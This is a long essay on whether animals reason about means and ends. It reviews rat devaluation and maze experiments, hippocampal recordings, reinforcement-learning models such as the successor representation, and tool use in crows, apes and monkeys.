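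Such a rat might slow down simply because it is full or busy eating. An experimenter can test for this by giving the rat two actions that earn different foods, then making only one food free. A rat that knows what its actions do should cut back on the action that earns the free food and carry on with the other.

*The three principles of action* describes a harsher change, in which pressing the lever stops food from arriving. A goal-directed rat should stop pressing, whereas a rat pressing from habit should continue. But a habit that no longer produces food should also weaken eventually, so it matters how quickly pressing declines. The rat also has to experience the new arrangement before it can respond, so devaluation is the cleaner test of whether behaviour changes before the rat could have learned from new rewards.

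Dickinson later combined the two criteria in a single definition, which the lecture notes *Instrumental Actions* quote from a 2016 chapter. An action is goal-directed if a representation of the causal relation between action and outcome interacts with a representation of the outcome's current value "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal". According to the notes, these two representations correspond roughly to belief and desire. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) are similarly cautious in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*. They describe "belief-like" representations of what is probable and "desire-like" representations of what is valuable, and give the example of a rat that pulls a lever for food.

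### Finding out what one wants

Desire turned out to work more strangely than the definition suggests. Savanah's *Can Rats Reason?* tells the story behind the discovery. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson tried watermelon for the first time at a market stall and found it excellent for thirst. That evening he was violently sick from red wine. When he was thirsty again a couple of days later, he went back for more watermelon, but the taste now disgusted him. He had developed an aversion to the new food, although the wine had made him sick, and he didn't know about the aversion until he took another bite.

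Balleine and Dickinson repeated the episode with rats in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session. Half of them received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and half received it six hours later, too late for them to associate the resulting illness with the sugar. The experimenters then gave half of each group sugar solution and the other half water. Finally, with the lever no longer producing anything, they counted lever presses and visits to the recess where the sugar solution used to arrive.

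| Injection | Drink before the test | Lever presses | Visits to the recess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Sugar solution | 62 | 61 |
| Immediate | Water | 130 | 53 |
| Six hours later | Sugar solution | 120 | 110 |
| Six hours later | Water | 132 | 148 |

The rats that had been ill straight after the sugar and then drank only water behaved like Dickinson on his way back to the market, pressing the lever as much as rats with no aversion. But they visited the recess less than half as often as the six-hour rats that drank water, so the aversion had already affected their visits but not their pressing. Only the rats that had tasted the sugar again pressed less.

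Balleine and Dickinson called this incentive learning. They proposed that pairing sugar with illness leaves a latent connection between the two. On their account, the rat feels the effect of this connection when it next tastes the sugar, and it then records a new value for sugar, on which its pressing depends. If the sugar had just become a signal for illness, one pairing should have been enough to reduce pressing.

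Hunger works in a similar way. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a new food. He then tested some of them hungry and some not, with no food available, and both groups pressed at the same rate. Hunger increased pressing only in rats that had already eaten the new food while hungry. It seems a rat can need a food without yet wanting it, at least in the sense of "wanting" that guides its lever pressing.

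The psychologist Robert Rescorla (not the philosopher Michael Rescorla, who wrote about Chrysippus' dog) found evidence against this account. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. He then paired one of the foods with illness once. Without tasting that food again, the rats did less of the action that had earned it. His design also gave each rat a choice between two actions, unlike an experiment with a single lever.

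Balleine and colleagues thought the answer might lie in how close an action is to the food. In their own lever experiments, rats had to push open a panel after pressing to reach the reward, but in Rescorla's apparatus they did not. So they trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for a reward of sugar solution. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and half did the reverse. In the one session with sugar, the eight rats that would be injected immediately afterwards performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times. The eight that would be injected six hours later performed them 5.5 and 6.5 times a minute.

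The next day, when neither action was rewarded, the rats that had been injected immediately did the second action less than the other group but did the first just as much. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after the sugar, and half then tasted it again, which reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

Balleine and colleagues concluded that a direct, learned response to the expectation of food controls actions close to the reward, while actions further away depend on a value that the animal must learn by tasting. If so, not every devaluation effect is evidence for Dickinson's kind of goal-directed action, because a rat that avoids the last step before the food may only be showing its disgust. This worry applies less to the original experiment than to one with a single pairing of food with illness, because the rats in the original kept eating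 pellets after they first fell ill and so could learn the new value.

Incentive learning suggests that a rat's desire for sugar is a stored estimate of how good sugar is, which can be out of date. That makes it more like an ordinary desire than a bodily drive, because a person too can want something she would no longer enjoy. In correspondence with Savanah, Dickinson went further and described the stored value as an abstract representation that enters into inference and is "highly conceptual". But the estimate would be out of date in the same way if it were just a single number attached to the taste of sugar and revised only when the rat tastes it.

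### Purposes without reflection

In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Stephen Butterfill uses these rats to argue that there are two ways of acting for a purpose. Some actions, which he calls information-based but unreflective, happen because they are in fact a reasonable way to achieve the agent's goal. Others are done for reasons, which means they happen partly because the agent *takes* them to be reasonable. Suppose someone sees the last bus about to leave and starts to run. She might catch it before it goes, or the driver might see her running and wait. Either possibility would be a good reason to run, but she may have neither in mind.

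The distinction comes from a disagreement about how to explain actions. Suppose Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given any flowers. Philosophers whom Butterfill calls Mentalists hold that the contents of Ashwin's mind determine which of these facts was his reason. Those he calls Teleologists, such as Ruth Millikan, hold that it depends on the conditions under which actions like his normally succeed. Butterfill thinks each side is right about one kind of action.

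In his example of an action done for reasons, Tom wants to impress Ayesha and overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom has a purpose, but he is being irrational by his own standards. A theory that identifies his reasons with the normal conditions for success has trouble describing this, because it implies that his reasons always favour what he does.

Butterfill uses the rat as an example of an unreflective action. It keeps pressing the lever for sugar it is averse to, and stops once it has encountered the sugar again. He argues that an associative account would predict less pressing from the start, so the rat must be acting for a purpose, even though rats are unlikely to think about reasons as reasons.

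This argument needs repair because a plain habit also predicts that the rat will keep pressing until it meets the sugar again. In Butterfill's simplified version of the experiment, the rat meets the sugar by pressing the lever, so the disgusting taste could simply act as punishment for pressing. The real experiment is stronger than his retelling because the rats tasted the sugar away from the lever and then pressed less when they returned to it, which a habit can't explain.

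Even with this repair, the argument does not settle the dispute between the propositional and precursor views. Butterfill allows that rats may have beliefs, and denies only that they are aware of their reasons as reasons. A creature could draw inferences from beliefs and desires without considering whether those beliefs justify its actions, so the propositional view could be true of an unreflective rat.

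### Rational or associative

In 1985 Dickinson took something close to the propositional view. In a passage Savanah quotes, he argued that a rat must store its knowledge about an action and its goal in "propositional-like form" so that practical inference can turn that knowledge into behaviour. By 2012 he was arguing that this capacity for practical reasoning emerges from associative processes, a considerable retreat if we take the earlier claim literally.

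Savanah doubts that rats reason, in the sense of making conscious inferences that use concepts. Savanah reviews five lines of research, including causal inference, and judges the watermelon experiments probably the most convincing but still not enough to show reasoning. One objection is that a rat that had concluded "this lever gives a drink that makes me sick" should stop pressing altogether, whereas the rats that tasted the sugar again still pressed 62 times. Butterfill's two processes explain the continued pressing fairly well. People also keep up habits after their reasons for them have gone. In a study that Butterfill cites, cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit ate more than others even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it.

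Savanah's own explanation uses the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, something the environment offers an animal, such as a surface to walk on or a substance to eat. The rat learns that the lever affords a drink. When it tastes the drink again, it learns that the drink affords poisoning. On this account, the rat needs no concepts, and its desires are visceral rather than abstract.

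It is unclear how much Savanah's affordance account differs from Dickinson's later definition. The rat still has information about what the lever delivers and how good or bad that is, and the two still have to combine before its pressing changes. Savanah drops the claim that either piece of information is conceptual. That makes the account a version of the precursor view, and a rat that fits it could still be goal-directed.

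Savanah proposes a harder test. Rats would learn separately to push two blocks of different heights, to climb the lower one, and to expect food on a high platform that they reached by a ramp. The experimenter would then remove the ramp, so that a rat could get the food only by pushing the blocks together under the platform as a staircase, which it had never done before. Savanah would accept a single success as proof of reasoning, and predicts that no rat will ever manage it. Success would be impressive, but failure would not show much about whether a rat reasons when it stops pressing a lever, since a rat might be able to reason about one step but not plan several. Savanah also wants the test to require behavior that no mathematical model without concepts could imitate. This requirement is hard to apply, because if reasoning is a kind of computation, as Fodor thought, a model could imitate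 reasoning too.

Papineau and Heyes raise a different objection in *Rational or associative?*, arguing that the contrast researchers draw between reasoning animals and merely conditioned ones is too unclear to guide experiments. Their example is a study of Japanese quail by Akins and Zentall. Each quail watched another bird work a lever with its beak or with its feet. The watcher later tended to use the same method only if the other bird had got food for it.

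The watching quail appears to reason that it should peck too, because it wants food and believes that pecking produced food for the other bird. Papineau and Heyes then describe a habit that would produce the same behavior. Quail feed in company, so the sight of another bird eating may itself have become rewarding. If watchers also tend to copy blindly, that reward would strengthen the copying only when the other bird ate.

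A devaluation test could distinguish these two accounts. The observing bird would see pecking produce one food and stepping produce another, and would then eat its fill of one of them. A bird acting from habit should be unaffected, whereas a bird with beliefs about the foods should avoid the method that produced the food it has just eaten. Papineau and Heyes imagine that the quail pass this test, but deny that passing would show that the birds are rational. A bird might have associated each response with its outcome, and its lack of appetite for one food might then block the response linked to that food. Dickinson had published a model of this kind in 1994.

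So devaluation rules out a connection that runs only from situation to response, but leaves open a richer network of associations that includes the outcome. Some learning algorithms can pass the test without searching ahead through possible results. Papineau and Heyes add that an animal that has learned "pressing here leads to food" in this way carries information about cause and effect, which combines with its hunger much as premises combine in a practical inference. They see no clear point at which such a process becomes representation.

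Papineau and Heyes do see limits on what associative learning can do. Suppose that a quail connects the sight of another bird pecking with the sight of that bird eating. In a sense the quail now has the information that pecking leads to food, but it can't use that information to guide its own pecking. This is the opposite of inferential promiscuity. Papineau and Heyes think it is a mistake to treat rationality as freedom from all such limits, because every animal's thinking has some. They think researchers should ask instead which transitions a given animal can make.

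One way to test a rat's knowledge that pressing a lever produces pellets is to see what else the rat can do with it. Suppose the rat no longer wants to eat the pellets, and then learns in another chamber that dropping one down a hole opens a door to water. If it returns to the lever thirsty and presses to get a pellet for the hole, it is using its knowledge for a purpose that played no part in its training. That would be good evidence of flexible means–end thinking. But it wouldn't show whether the rat's knowledge is sentence-like, because a system that linked its predictions from lever to pellet to door could do the same without anything like a sentence.

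## Rats at a maze junction

A rat that comes to a fork in a maze sometimes stops, turns its head towards one arm and then the other, and only then runs. Muenzinger and Gentry described this in 1931, and the American psychologist Edward Tolman took it up later in the decade. Their name for it, vicarious trial and error (VTE), implies that the rat tries out each arm in imagination before running down one. Papale, Stott and colleagues (2012) point out in *Interactions between deliberation and delay-discounting in rats* that nobody could test this theory directly at the time.

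Unlike the rat at the lever, which could only press or not press, a rat at a maze junction has two paths to choose from. An experimenter can name both in advance, and the rat might be considering both when it pauses.

VTE changes as a rat learns. Tolman distinguished three phases, which *The hippocampus and exploration* summarises. At first the rat chooses more or less at random and doesn't look back and forth. VTE then becomes common while the rat's choices improve, and stops once they level off. It can return if the experimenter changes the task. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, VTE is also more common when the two outcomes differ little in value. One would expect this pattern if rats deliberated while a choice was hard and relied on habit afterwards. But the sights at the two arms might just draw the rat's head one way and then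 the other, which would look much the same from above.

### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular spot. Researchers can estimate a rat's location from the firing of many place cells at once. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, examined how these estimates changed while a rat paused at a fork in a maze.

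Johnson (2008) describes the experiment more fully in *On the use of cognitive maps*. One maze had four T-shaped junctions in a row, with food on only one side after the last. The correct sequence changed from day to day, and a rat turning at random would complete one lap in sixteen without error. The other maze had a single junction, and a tone signalled which side would have food, low for left and high for right. Electrodes recorded 237 cells in three rats over four sessions, with 33 to 72 cells per session.

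The estimated position generally matched the rat's real one. But when a rat paused at a choice point, the estimate could move ahead of its body and down the available arms. In one example from the paper, this is clearest between 120 and 280 milliseconds into the sequence.

An estimate that differs from the rat's real position might be an error, and researchers often treat it as one. Johnson therefore checked whether the cells for a single place fired together while the others stayed quiet, as they should if the activity represents a place further along the maze. Random firing would mix cells from all over the maze. The activity at the choice points was coherent in this sense, and it tended to occur when the rats showed VTE. Papale and colleagues also cite recordings from two other brain areas, where cells that respond to reward seem to represent the reward the rat expects.

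This resembles the ranking described at the start. But that evidence comes from only three rats, and later recordings suggest a less direct link with choosing. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, recorded 1,756 cells in twelve rats that had to choose between the left and right arms of a forked maze. As the rats approached the fork, the activity sometimes alternated between representing the left arm and the right, for about an eighth of a second each. This often happened while the rats were running fast, without looking back and forth, and the activity did not reliably predict which arm they took.

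So a rat can represent both arms without stopping to look at them. The failure to predict the choice is less damaging than it sounds, since a process that examines both options need not indicate which one the rat will choose while it is still examining them. A summary of recordings by Gu, Liu and colleagues poses a bigger problem for the idea that such activity produces decisions. Their rats often changed their minds on the way to a goal, and activity representing distant alternatives appeared only after the rats had begun to turn back. This activity predicted where they eventually went, so it may have helped them choose a new destination, but it came too late to explain why they abandoned the old one.

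Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with damage to the hippocampus were less accurate in a task where the location of the reward kept changing. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* notes in its review of this work that these rats also showed less VTE before they had found the reward. But the damage presumably also harms a rat's memory for places, so these results don't show whether the forward activity in particular matters.

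### When rats look both ways

Papale and colleagues tested rival explanations of VTE by looking at when it happens. On one side of a T-shaped maze, a rat got one food pellet after one second. On the other side, it got three pellets after a delay that started each session at between 1 and 30 seconds. This delay grew by a second each time the rat chose the larger reward and shrank by a second each time it chose the smaller one. A rat could therefore change the delay by going to the same side repeatedly, or hold it roughly steady by alternating.

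Eleven rats did this for up to 100 laps a session. Whatever the starting delay, they tended to adjust it to about seven seconds, then keep it there by alternating between the two options. In a separate experiment with four rats, the larger reward varied from one to five pellets, and the rats accepted longer delays for more pellets. Their choices evidently depended on the value of the two options.

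In 273 sessions, the researchers measured how much each rat's head changed direction at the fork. The rats looked back and forth more when they returned to the side they had just visited than when they alternated. This difference accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation in head movement, while how far into the session the lap came accounted for about 10 per cent.

Papale and colleagues concluded that the rats were searching through possible outcomes during VTE, because three other explanations did not fit the results. VTE reappeared late in the session whenever a rat broke off alternating to repeat a side. If it were a way of exploring the maze, it should have dropped sharply once the rat had found out which side had the delay and how long it was. VTE was also low when the delay was near the rat's preferred value, where it should have peaked if it reflected the difficulty of comparing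 two nearly equal rewards. Finally, VTE increased with delay, whereas an automatic response to sights associated with food should have been stronger for short delays.

The results fit that conclusion, but they could also come from rats correcting a turn they had started. Rats naturally tend to alternate between two arms, so going back to the same side means overriding that tendency. If a rat starts to turn the usual way and then corrects itself, the movement would register as looking back and forth. Something must have overridden the routine, but head movements can't show whether it was a search.

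### Three ways to choose

Computer scientists have worked out exactly what various decision-making methods store and calculate. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) compares several of these methods, three of which matter here. In the formulas below, $s$ is the rat's current location, $a$ is an action it can take there, and $s'$ is the location it reaches next. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

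**Stored action values.** The rat keeps one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action in each place. After taking the action and receiving reward $r$, it revises the number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

This rule adds one term to the rule for the strength of a lever-pressing habit. The new term, with $\gamma$, passes back the value of the best action in the next place, so a turn can gain value from food several steps later. The part in brackets measures how much better or worse things went than expected, and some dopamine neurons fire in a very similar pattern. In this kind of learning, called model-free, the rat keeps a record of how good turning left has been but not of why it was good.

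**Forward search.** Here the rat stores a world model, which consists of the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that an action leads to each next place and the reward $R(s,a)$ that comes with the action. It stores no long-run values. When it has to choose, it calculates them:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The right-hand side contains another $Q$, for the next place, which the rat works out in the same way, and so on until the route ends. This takes time, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps and branches.

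**The successor representation.** Peter Dayan proposed a method that lies between the other two. For each action, the rat stores how often it can expect to be in each place $x$ afterwards, written $M(s,a,x)$. Separately, it stores how rewarding each place is now, $R(x)$. To choose, it multiplies the two and adds up the results:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x} M(s,a,x)\, R(x)$$

It learns the predictions from its own movements:

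$$M(s,a,x) \leftarrow M(s,a,x) + \alpha\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}(s'=x) + \gamma\, M(s',a',x) - M(s,a,x)\,\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(s'=x)$ is 1 if the rat has just arrived at $x$ and 0 otherwise. The rule has the same form as the one for stored values, but it tracks visits instead of food. Choosing takes a single round of multiplying and adding, however long the route. The drawback is the memory needed to store a prediction for every pairing of a starting point with a later place.

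### One maze, two changes

Suppose a left turn at a junction leads down a corridor to room A, which has 10 units of food, and a right turn leads down another corridor to room B, which has 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\gamma$ be 1, so that the rat doesn't mind waiting.

After enough practice, a rat using any of the three methods turns left. With stored values, it has 10 stored for left and 6 for right. With a successor representation, it predicts that a left turn leads to one visit to A and none to B, which gives 1 × 10 + 0 × 6 = 10. It predicts the reverse for a right turn, which gives 6. With forward search, it traces the left turn to the corridor, the corridor to A, and A to 10 units of food, then does the same for the right turn.

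We now put the rat directly into room A, where it finds the room empty, and return it to the junction. A rat that relies on stored values still has 10 for left and 6 for right, because it has not yet turned left and found no reward, so it goes left. A rat with a successor representation has changed $R(A)$ to 0. Its predictions about where each turn leads are unchanged, so it computes 1 × 0 + 0 × 6 = 0 for left and 6 for right. Forward search gives the same answer, so both of these rats go right.

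For the other change, the experimenter puts the food back in A, and each rat starts again with what it originally knew. The experimenter then switches the far ends of the corridors, so that the left one leads to B and the right one to A. The rat learns this by walking to the end of each corridor from a point inside it, never from the junction. It should now turn right at the junction.

A rat that relies on stored values goes left, because it has updated the values of walking down each corridor but not the values of the two turns. A rat that uses the successor representation makes the same mistake. It has learned that walking down the left corridor leads to B, but it still predicts that turning left leads to one visit to A, so it values left at 1 × 10 and right at 1 × 6. A rat that uses forward search correctly goes right, because it reassembles each route from separate steps. Turning left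 leads to the left corridor, which now leads to B, for a total of 6, while turning right gives a total of 10.

| Method | Room A emptied (left, right) | Corridors switched (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | 10, 6: goes left, wrong | 10, 6: goes left, wrong |
| Successor representation | 0, 6: goes right | 10, 6: goes left, wrong |
| Forward search | 0, 6: goes right | 6, 10: goes right |

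In such a small maze, a rat could avoid the second mistake by looking one step ahead, to the corridors whose numbers it has just revised. This would not work if there were an extra stretch of corridor next to the junction that the rat did not revisit.

Replay is a more general remedy. Suppose that the rat rests after walking in the corridors and its brain replays memories of turning from the junction into each one. Each replay moves the predictions for a turn towards those for the corridor that follows it. With $\alpha$ at one half, one replay of each turn makes A and B equally likely whichever way the rat turns, so both turns are worth 8. After another replay of each, left is worth 7 and right is worth 9, so the rat turns right. The same replays would change the *stored values* from 10 and 6 to 8 and 8, and then to 7 and 9. Russek and colleagues explain that with enough replay, a learner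 that only stores values can match a planner, but not if it has had no time to replay or the situation is really new.

Brains do something that looks like replay. Johnson shows brain activity from a rat sitting at a feeder. The position estimated from that activity runs through the whole maze in 220 milliseconds, while the rat needed ten to twelve seconds to run the same route.

Forward search meets the precursor view's standard for fitting means to ends, but stored values alone don't. The successor representation is harder to classify because its values are current but its routes may be out of date. The rats' success in the lever devaluation experiment isn't evidence of forward search, because the experiment changed only the food's value and a rat using a successor representation would also have passed.

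Tolman's mazes included a test more like the switched corridors, in which a barrier blocks a familiar route. In simulations by Russek and colleagues, a learner with a successor representation learned of the barrier when right beside it, but still headed for the blocked passage when returned to the start. Some early experiments suggest that real animals can take a detour straight away. Russek and colleagues therefore think that animals don't rely on a successor representation alone, without replay or a model of single steps.

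### Two choices in a row

Researchers often test people with a task that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A person first chooses between a circle and a square. The circle usually leads to one pair of options and the square to another, but occasionally each leads to the other's pair. The four final options pay off with different probabilities, which drift slowly, so it helps to remember which one has paid off recently.

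Relying on stored values and searching ahead lead to different choices after an unusual transition. Say a woman chooses the circle, unexpectedly gets the pair of options that the square usually leads to, and wins. If she relies on stored values, the win makes her more likely to choose the circle again. If she searches ahead, she should choose the square, because it is more likely to lead back to the winning option. Studies typically find that a mixture of the two methods describes people's choices better than either alone.

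Hasz and Redish (2018) built a maze version of the two-step task for rats in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*. A left turn at the first fork led to one situation at the second fork 80 per cent of the time and to another 20 per cent of the time. A right turn reversed these odds. The second fork was always in the same spot, and sounds and displays indicated which situation the rat was in. All four final options gave food, but after different delays, which started between 1 and 30 seconds and drifted from lap to lap.

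Seven rats ran 26,481 laps in 357 sessions, and waited on average 3.3 seconds less for their food than simulated rats that chose at random. Hasz and Redish fitted three models to the choices and compared them on a standard score, where a difference of more than 7 counts as considerable. A model that only planned scored 94 points better than one that used only stored values, and a fixed mixture of the two scored 69 points better than the planning model. At the first fork, the rats looked back and forth less the more often they had repeated the same choices. At the second fork, this looking didn't decline with repetition, but it increased after an unusual transition. That fits the idea that an unexpected event interrupts a routine and restarts deliberation.

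But a habit can produce the same choices as the planner if its trigger includes what happened on the previous lap. Suppose quick food is worth 10 to the rat and slow food nothing, and on the last lap the rat found quick food in the situation that usually follows a right turn. Because delays drift slowly, the food there will probably be quick again. Turning right will take the rat back there 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 8, and turning left will do so 20 per cent of the time, for an average of 2. A rat that learns by trial and error can store these two averages under "quick food there last time".

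From then on, it will turn right after finding quick food there, even if it had reached that spot by an unlucky left turn. A planner would make the same choices on the trials that are supposed to separate the two methods. Yet this rat has no stored information about which turn leads where, and does not search ahead. Each of the seven rats ran more than 3,300 laps, which seems like enough to learn a few such habits. The planning model's excellent fit is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it first appears, because none of the three models represented a habit like this. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* argues more broadly that current experiments sometimes mismeasure how much an agent relies on each method.

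An experimenter could distinguish the clever habit from planning by reversing the odds, so that a left turn usually leads where a right turn used to. A rat that plans would change its first turn as soon as it learned the new odds, while a rat relying on the habit would keep making the old turn until enough laps had turned out badly.

### Routes and rewards in people

Experiments on people have also separated changes in reward from changes in route. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes one in which participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see each sequence only from its second stimulus onward. In one condition, the two rewards have swapped. In the other, the third stimuli have swapped, and each has kept its old reward. Finally, the participants choose between the two first stimuli, which they haven't seen since the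 change.

In both conditions, the sequence that used to end badly now ends well, so a planner should switch in both. Someone relying on stored values should switch in neither, and someone with a successor representation should switch only when the rewards have swapped. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites an experiment by Ida Momennejad and others in which people did have trouble when the transitions changed. The experimenters described this tendency as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

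This is some evidence that people use something like a successor representation, but a planner that learns slowly about routes could have the same trouble. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the maze with the two rooms, one visit to the empty room A would lower this planner's estimate of the food there from 10 to 1, and it would go right. But after one walk down each switched corridor, it would still give the old layout a probability of 0.7. Left would then be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 and right 7.2, so it would go left, just as a successor representation would. After a second walk down each corridor, right would be worth 8.04 and left 7.96, so it would go right.

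More practice in the corridors should therefore help a slow planner, but a learner with a successor representation and no replay will fail the test no matter how often it walks them. With replay, that learner should do better if it rests before the test. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) report in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* that replay away from the task helps people plan. We would learn more from an experiment that varied both practice and rest than from one that recorded only whether people switched.

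The successor representation has another weakness, which can appear even when no route has changed, because its predictions depend on what the animal usually does. Suppose the left corridor splits into a branch with 10 units of food and a branch with 2, and the right corridor leads to 12. The rat normally turns right, and when it goes left it always takes the better branch. It then discovers, from inside the neglected branch, that the food there has increased to 20. It should now turn left, but it predicts no visits to that branch after a left turn, so its estimate for turning left stays at 10 and it turns right. A rat using forward search would find the 20 units and turn left.

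### From behaviour to format

A rat that passes both maze tests on its first try, with no chance to replay, is not relying on stored values or on an ordinary successor representation. If it has had time to rest, its behaviour is compatible with all three methods. None of these results directly shows whether what the rat stores is propositional.

The two tests do bear on one part of that question, whether the stored information has reusable parts. A stored value of 10 for turning left has no part that stands for room A, so news about the room can't affect it. A successor representation has two parts that refer to room A, the prediction of a visit and the room's value, so news about its food changes the value of every turn that leads there. A world model also has a separate entry for each step, so what the rat learns about one corridor can change its estimate of any route that includes it.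 The rat can use the same entries for whatever goal it has next.

A defender of the propositional view could treat forward search as a kind of practical inference. Left leads to this corridor, this corridor leads to A, there is food in A, and the rat wants food, so it turns left. Each entry in the model can be accurate or inaccurate, and the entries combine according to what they represent. This is much like Aristotle's example of reasoning from the need for a coat back to the first step in making one.

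But the resemblance is limited, because the entries combine only in one fixed calculation, which derives expected food from places and actions. The system has no entry for "one of these corridors leads to A" or "if the left corridor has changed, so has the right", and cannot form one. By the definition used here, it has inference in the statistician's sense without propositional attitudes.

The recordings offer a little evidence that the rat represents the maze with something like a map rather than a list of sentences. At a fork, the position estimated from the recordings moves forward along the arms, passing through the places in between. A list of sentences could link "left" to "A" without representing those places. Whether moving across a map can itself be reasoning is a separate dispute, discussed earlier in the case of the dog at the fork.

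A small change to the maze would test for something closer to the missing "if". The experimenter switches the corridors as before, but lets the rat walk down only the left one, where it now finds B. If the rat stores each corridor separately, it still expects the right corridor to lead to B, so both turns are worth 6 and it should choose each about equally often. A rat that worked out that A must now be on the right would go right for the 10 units.

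A rat that had met both layouts before might instead succeed by keeping a complete map of each and switching maps when it found B on the left. Johnson describes recordings in which the rat hippocampus switched between several maps of one environment in the middle of a task. To rule out this explanation, the experimenter would have to use a rat that had never seen the corridors switched.

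## Apes and crows that find a means to an end

A rat at a junction only has to choose between existing paths, but other animals seem to create a means to their ends. On an island with plenty of coconuts and about 1,000 rhesus monkeys, Comins and colleagues (2011) found one monkey, 84J, that could open them. He carried a coconut to a concrete dock, the hardest and flattest surface on the island, and cracked it there with an unusual toss.

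Moving a coconut to the dock doesn't make it taste better. 84J may move it because he sees that the concrete would break the shell, much as the woman with the package fetches scissors because they would cut the tape. Or perhaps a coconut once broke when he happened to drop it on the dock, and he has kept doing it since. Comins and colleagues allowed that he might have learned by trial and error. We can't tell which explanation is true by watching a monkey that is already skilled.

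### One tool to get another

Experimenters have more control when they work with captive animals. In a typical task, food lies too deep in a tube for an animal to reach with a short stick. A longer stick would reach it, but the animal must first use the short stick to pull the longer one in. New Caledonian crows, rooks and great apes have all used one tool to get another. The first step is interesting because it gets the animal a tool but no food.

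A crow could learn to do this without understanding what the long stick is for. Suppose it first learns to get food with the long stick. After enough meals, getting hold of that stick becomes rewarding in itself. If the crow later happens to drag the long stick closer while playing with the short one, this reward makes it more likely to repeat what it just did. The rule for stored action values in the maze has the same effect. With food worth 10 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, using the long stick comes to be worth 10, and fetching it with the short stick 9. The crow then performs both steps in the right order, although it has stored nothing about what either stick does.

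Psychologists call this chaining, and many experiments don't rule it out. Experimenters often train the steps one at a time. They also often place the stick an animal can reach close to the one it can't, so the animal may knock the second loose while fiddling with the first.

An experimenter could test for a chain by making the food unattractive outside the task, as with the rats at the lever, or by moving the food to the mouth of the tube, where the short stick can reach it. In the second test, a crow running through a chain should still fetch the long stick first, at least for a few trials, while a crow that knows what the long stick is for should go straight for the food.

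Passing such a test would still not show how much the crow knows about sticks. Seed, Clayton and colleagues compare two kinds of tool in *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*. Many people use a television's remote control without knowing how it works, and they could learn to point it away from the set if it only worked that way. But someone who rakes in food with a stick knows that the stick moves the food by pushing against it, and would find it hard to learn to push food away to bring it closer.

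So an animal that understands a mechanism may adjust *more slowly* than one that doesn't when an experimenter reverses the usual effect of its action. Dickinson therefore suggested that sensitivity to such changes should no longer be necessary evidence of goal-directed action, but should be sufficient when combined with sensitivity to the outcome's value. Apes and birds of the crow family show some knowledge of connection, weight and solidity. Seed and colleagues left open whether the animals fit this knowledge into a wider understanding of causes.

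### The case for a human-only ability

Descartes held that reason is a universal instrument, good for every kind of problem, and that animals have none. More recent arguments are narrower. In 2001, David Papineau argued that means–end reasoning requires explicit general information. 84J behaves as if he knew that hard surfaces crack shells, but this may only mean his habit works because hard surfaces crack shells. If the information were explicit, 84J could combine it with other general information and reach new conclusions. For example, if he also knew that boulders are hard, he could infer that a boulder would work when he can't get to the dock.

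A related worry is that an animal may know about causes only from its own point of view. It learns what follows from its own actions, but learns nothing it can use from seeing a coconut fall onto rocks. Papineau was attracted to the idea that language freed humans from such limits, although he allowed that our ancestors might have played out possible actions in the mind's eye. In a later paper, he and Heyes were much more doubtful about drawing a line between rational and associative animals.

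According to Ruth Millikan, simple animals are guided by states that describe a situation and direct a response at once. She calls these states pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a mouse smells a cat, the same state registers the cat and directs the mouse's response, so the mouse doesn't need to consult a separate wish to stay alive. In Millikan's view, even clever animals solve only the problems they encounter in perception, by choosing among possibilities that they can perceive or know to lie a little beyond what they perceive.

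Western scrub jays are a difficult case for this claim because they seem to prepare for the next day's breakfast, which they cannot yet see, hear or smell. In an experiment by Raby and colleagues (2007), jays learned that they would get peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and kibble in another. When they could store food, they put kibble in the peanut compartment and peanuts in the kibble compartment.

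Sara Shettleworth objected that the jays might simply spread each food around, hiding peanuts in places they don't associate with peanuts. Seed and colleagues propose testing this by giving the jays both foods in both compartments, with kibble for breakfast and peanuts for tea in one, and the reverse in the other. A jay that was only spreading its food around would then have no reason to prefer either compartment for its peanuts. If it still stored peanuts in the compartment where it would get kibble for breakfast, it would be preparing for a particular meal.

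### A possible means without language

Philosophers who credit animals with means–end reasoning can reply to Papineau without relying on jays, by denying that the animal needs to know a general law. Most people who crack coconuts don't know the complicated physics involved. 84J only needs to grasp that tossing this coconut on this dock will make the difference between a closed shell and an open one.

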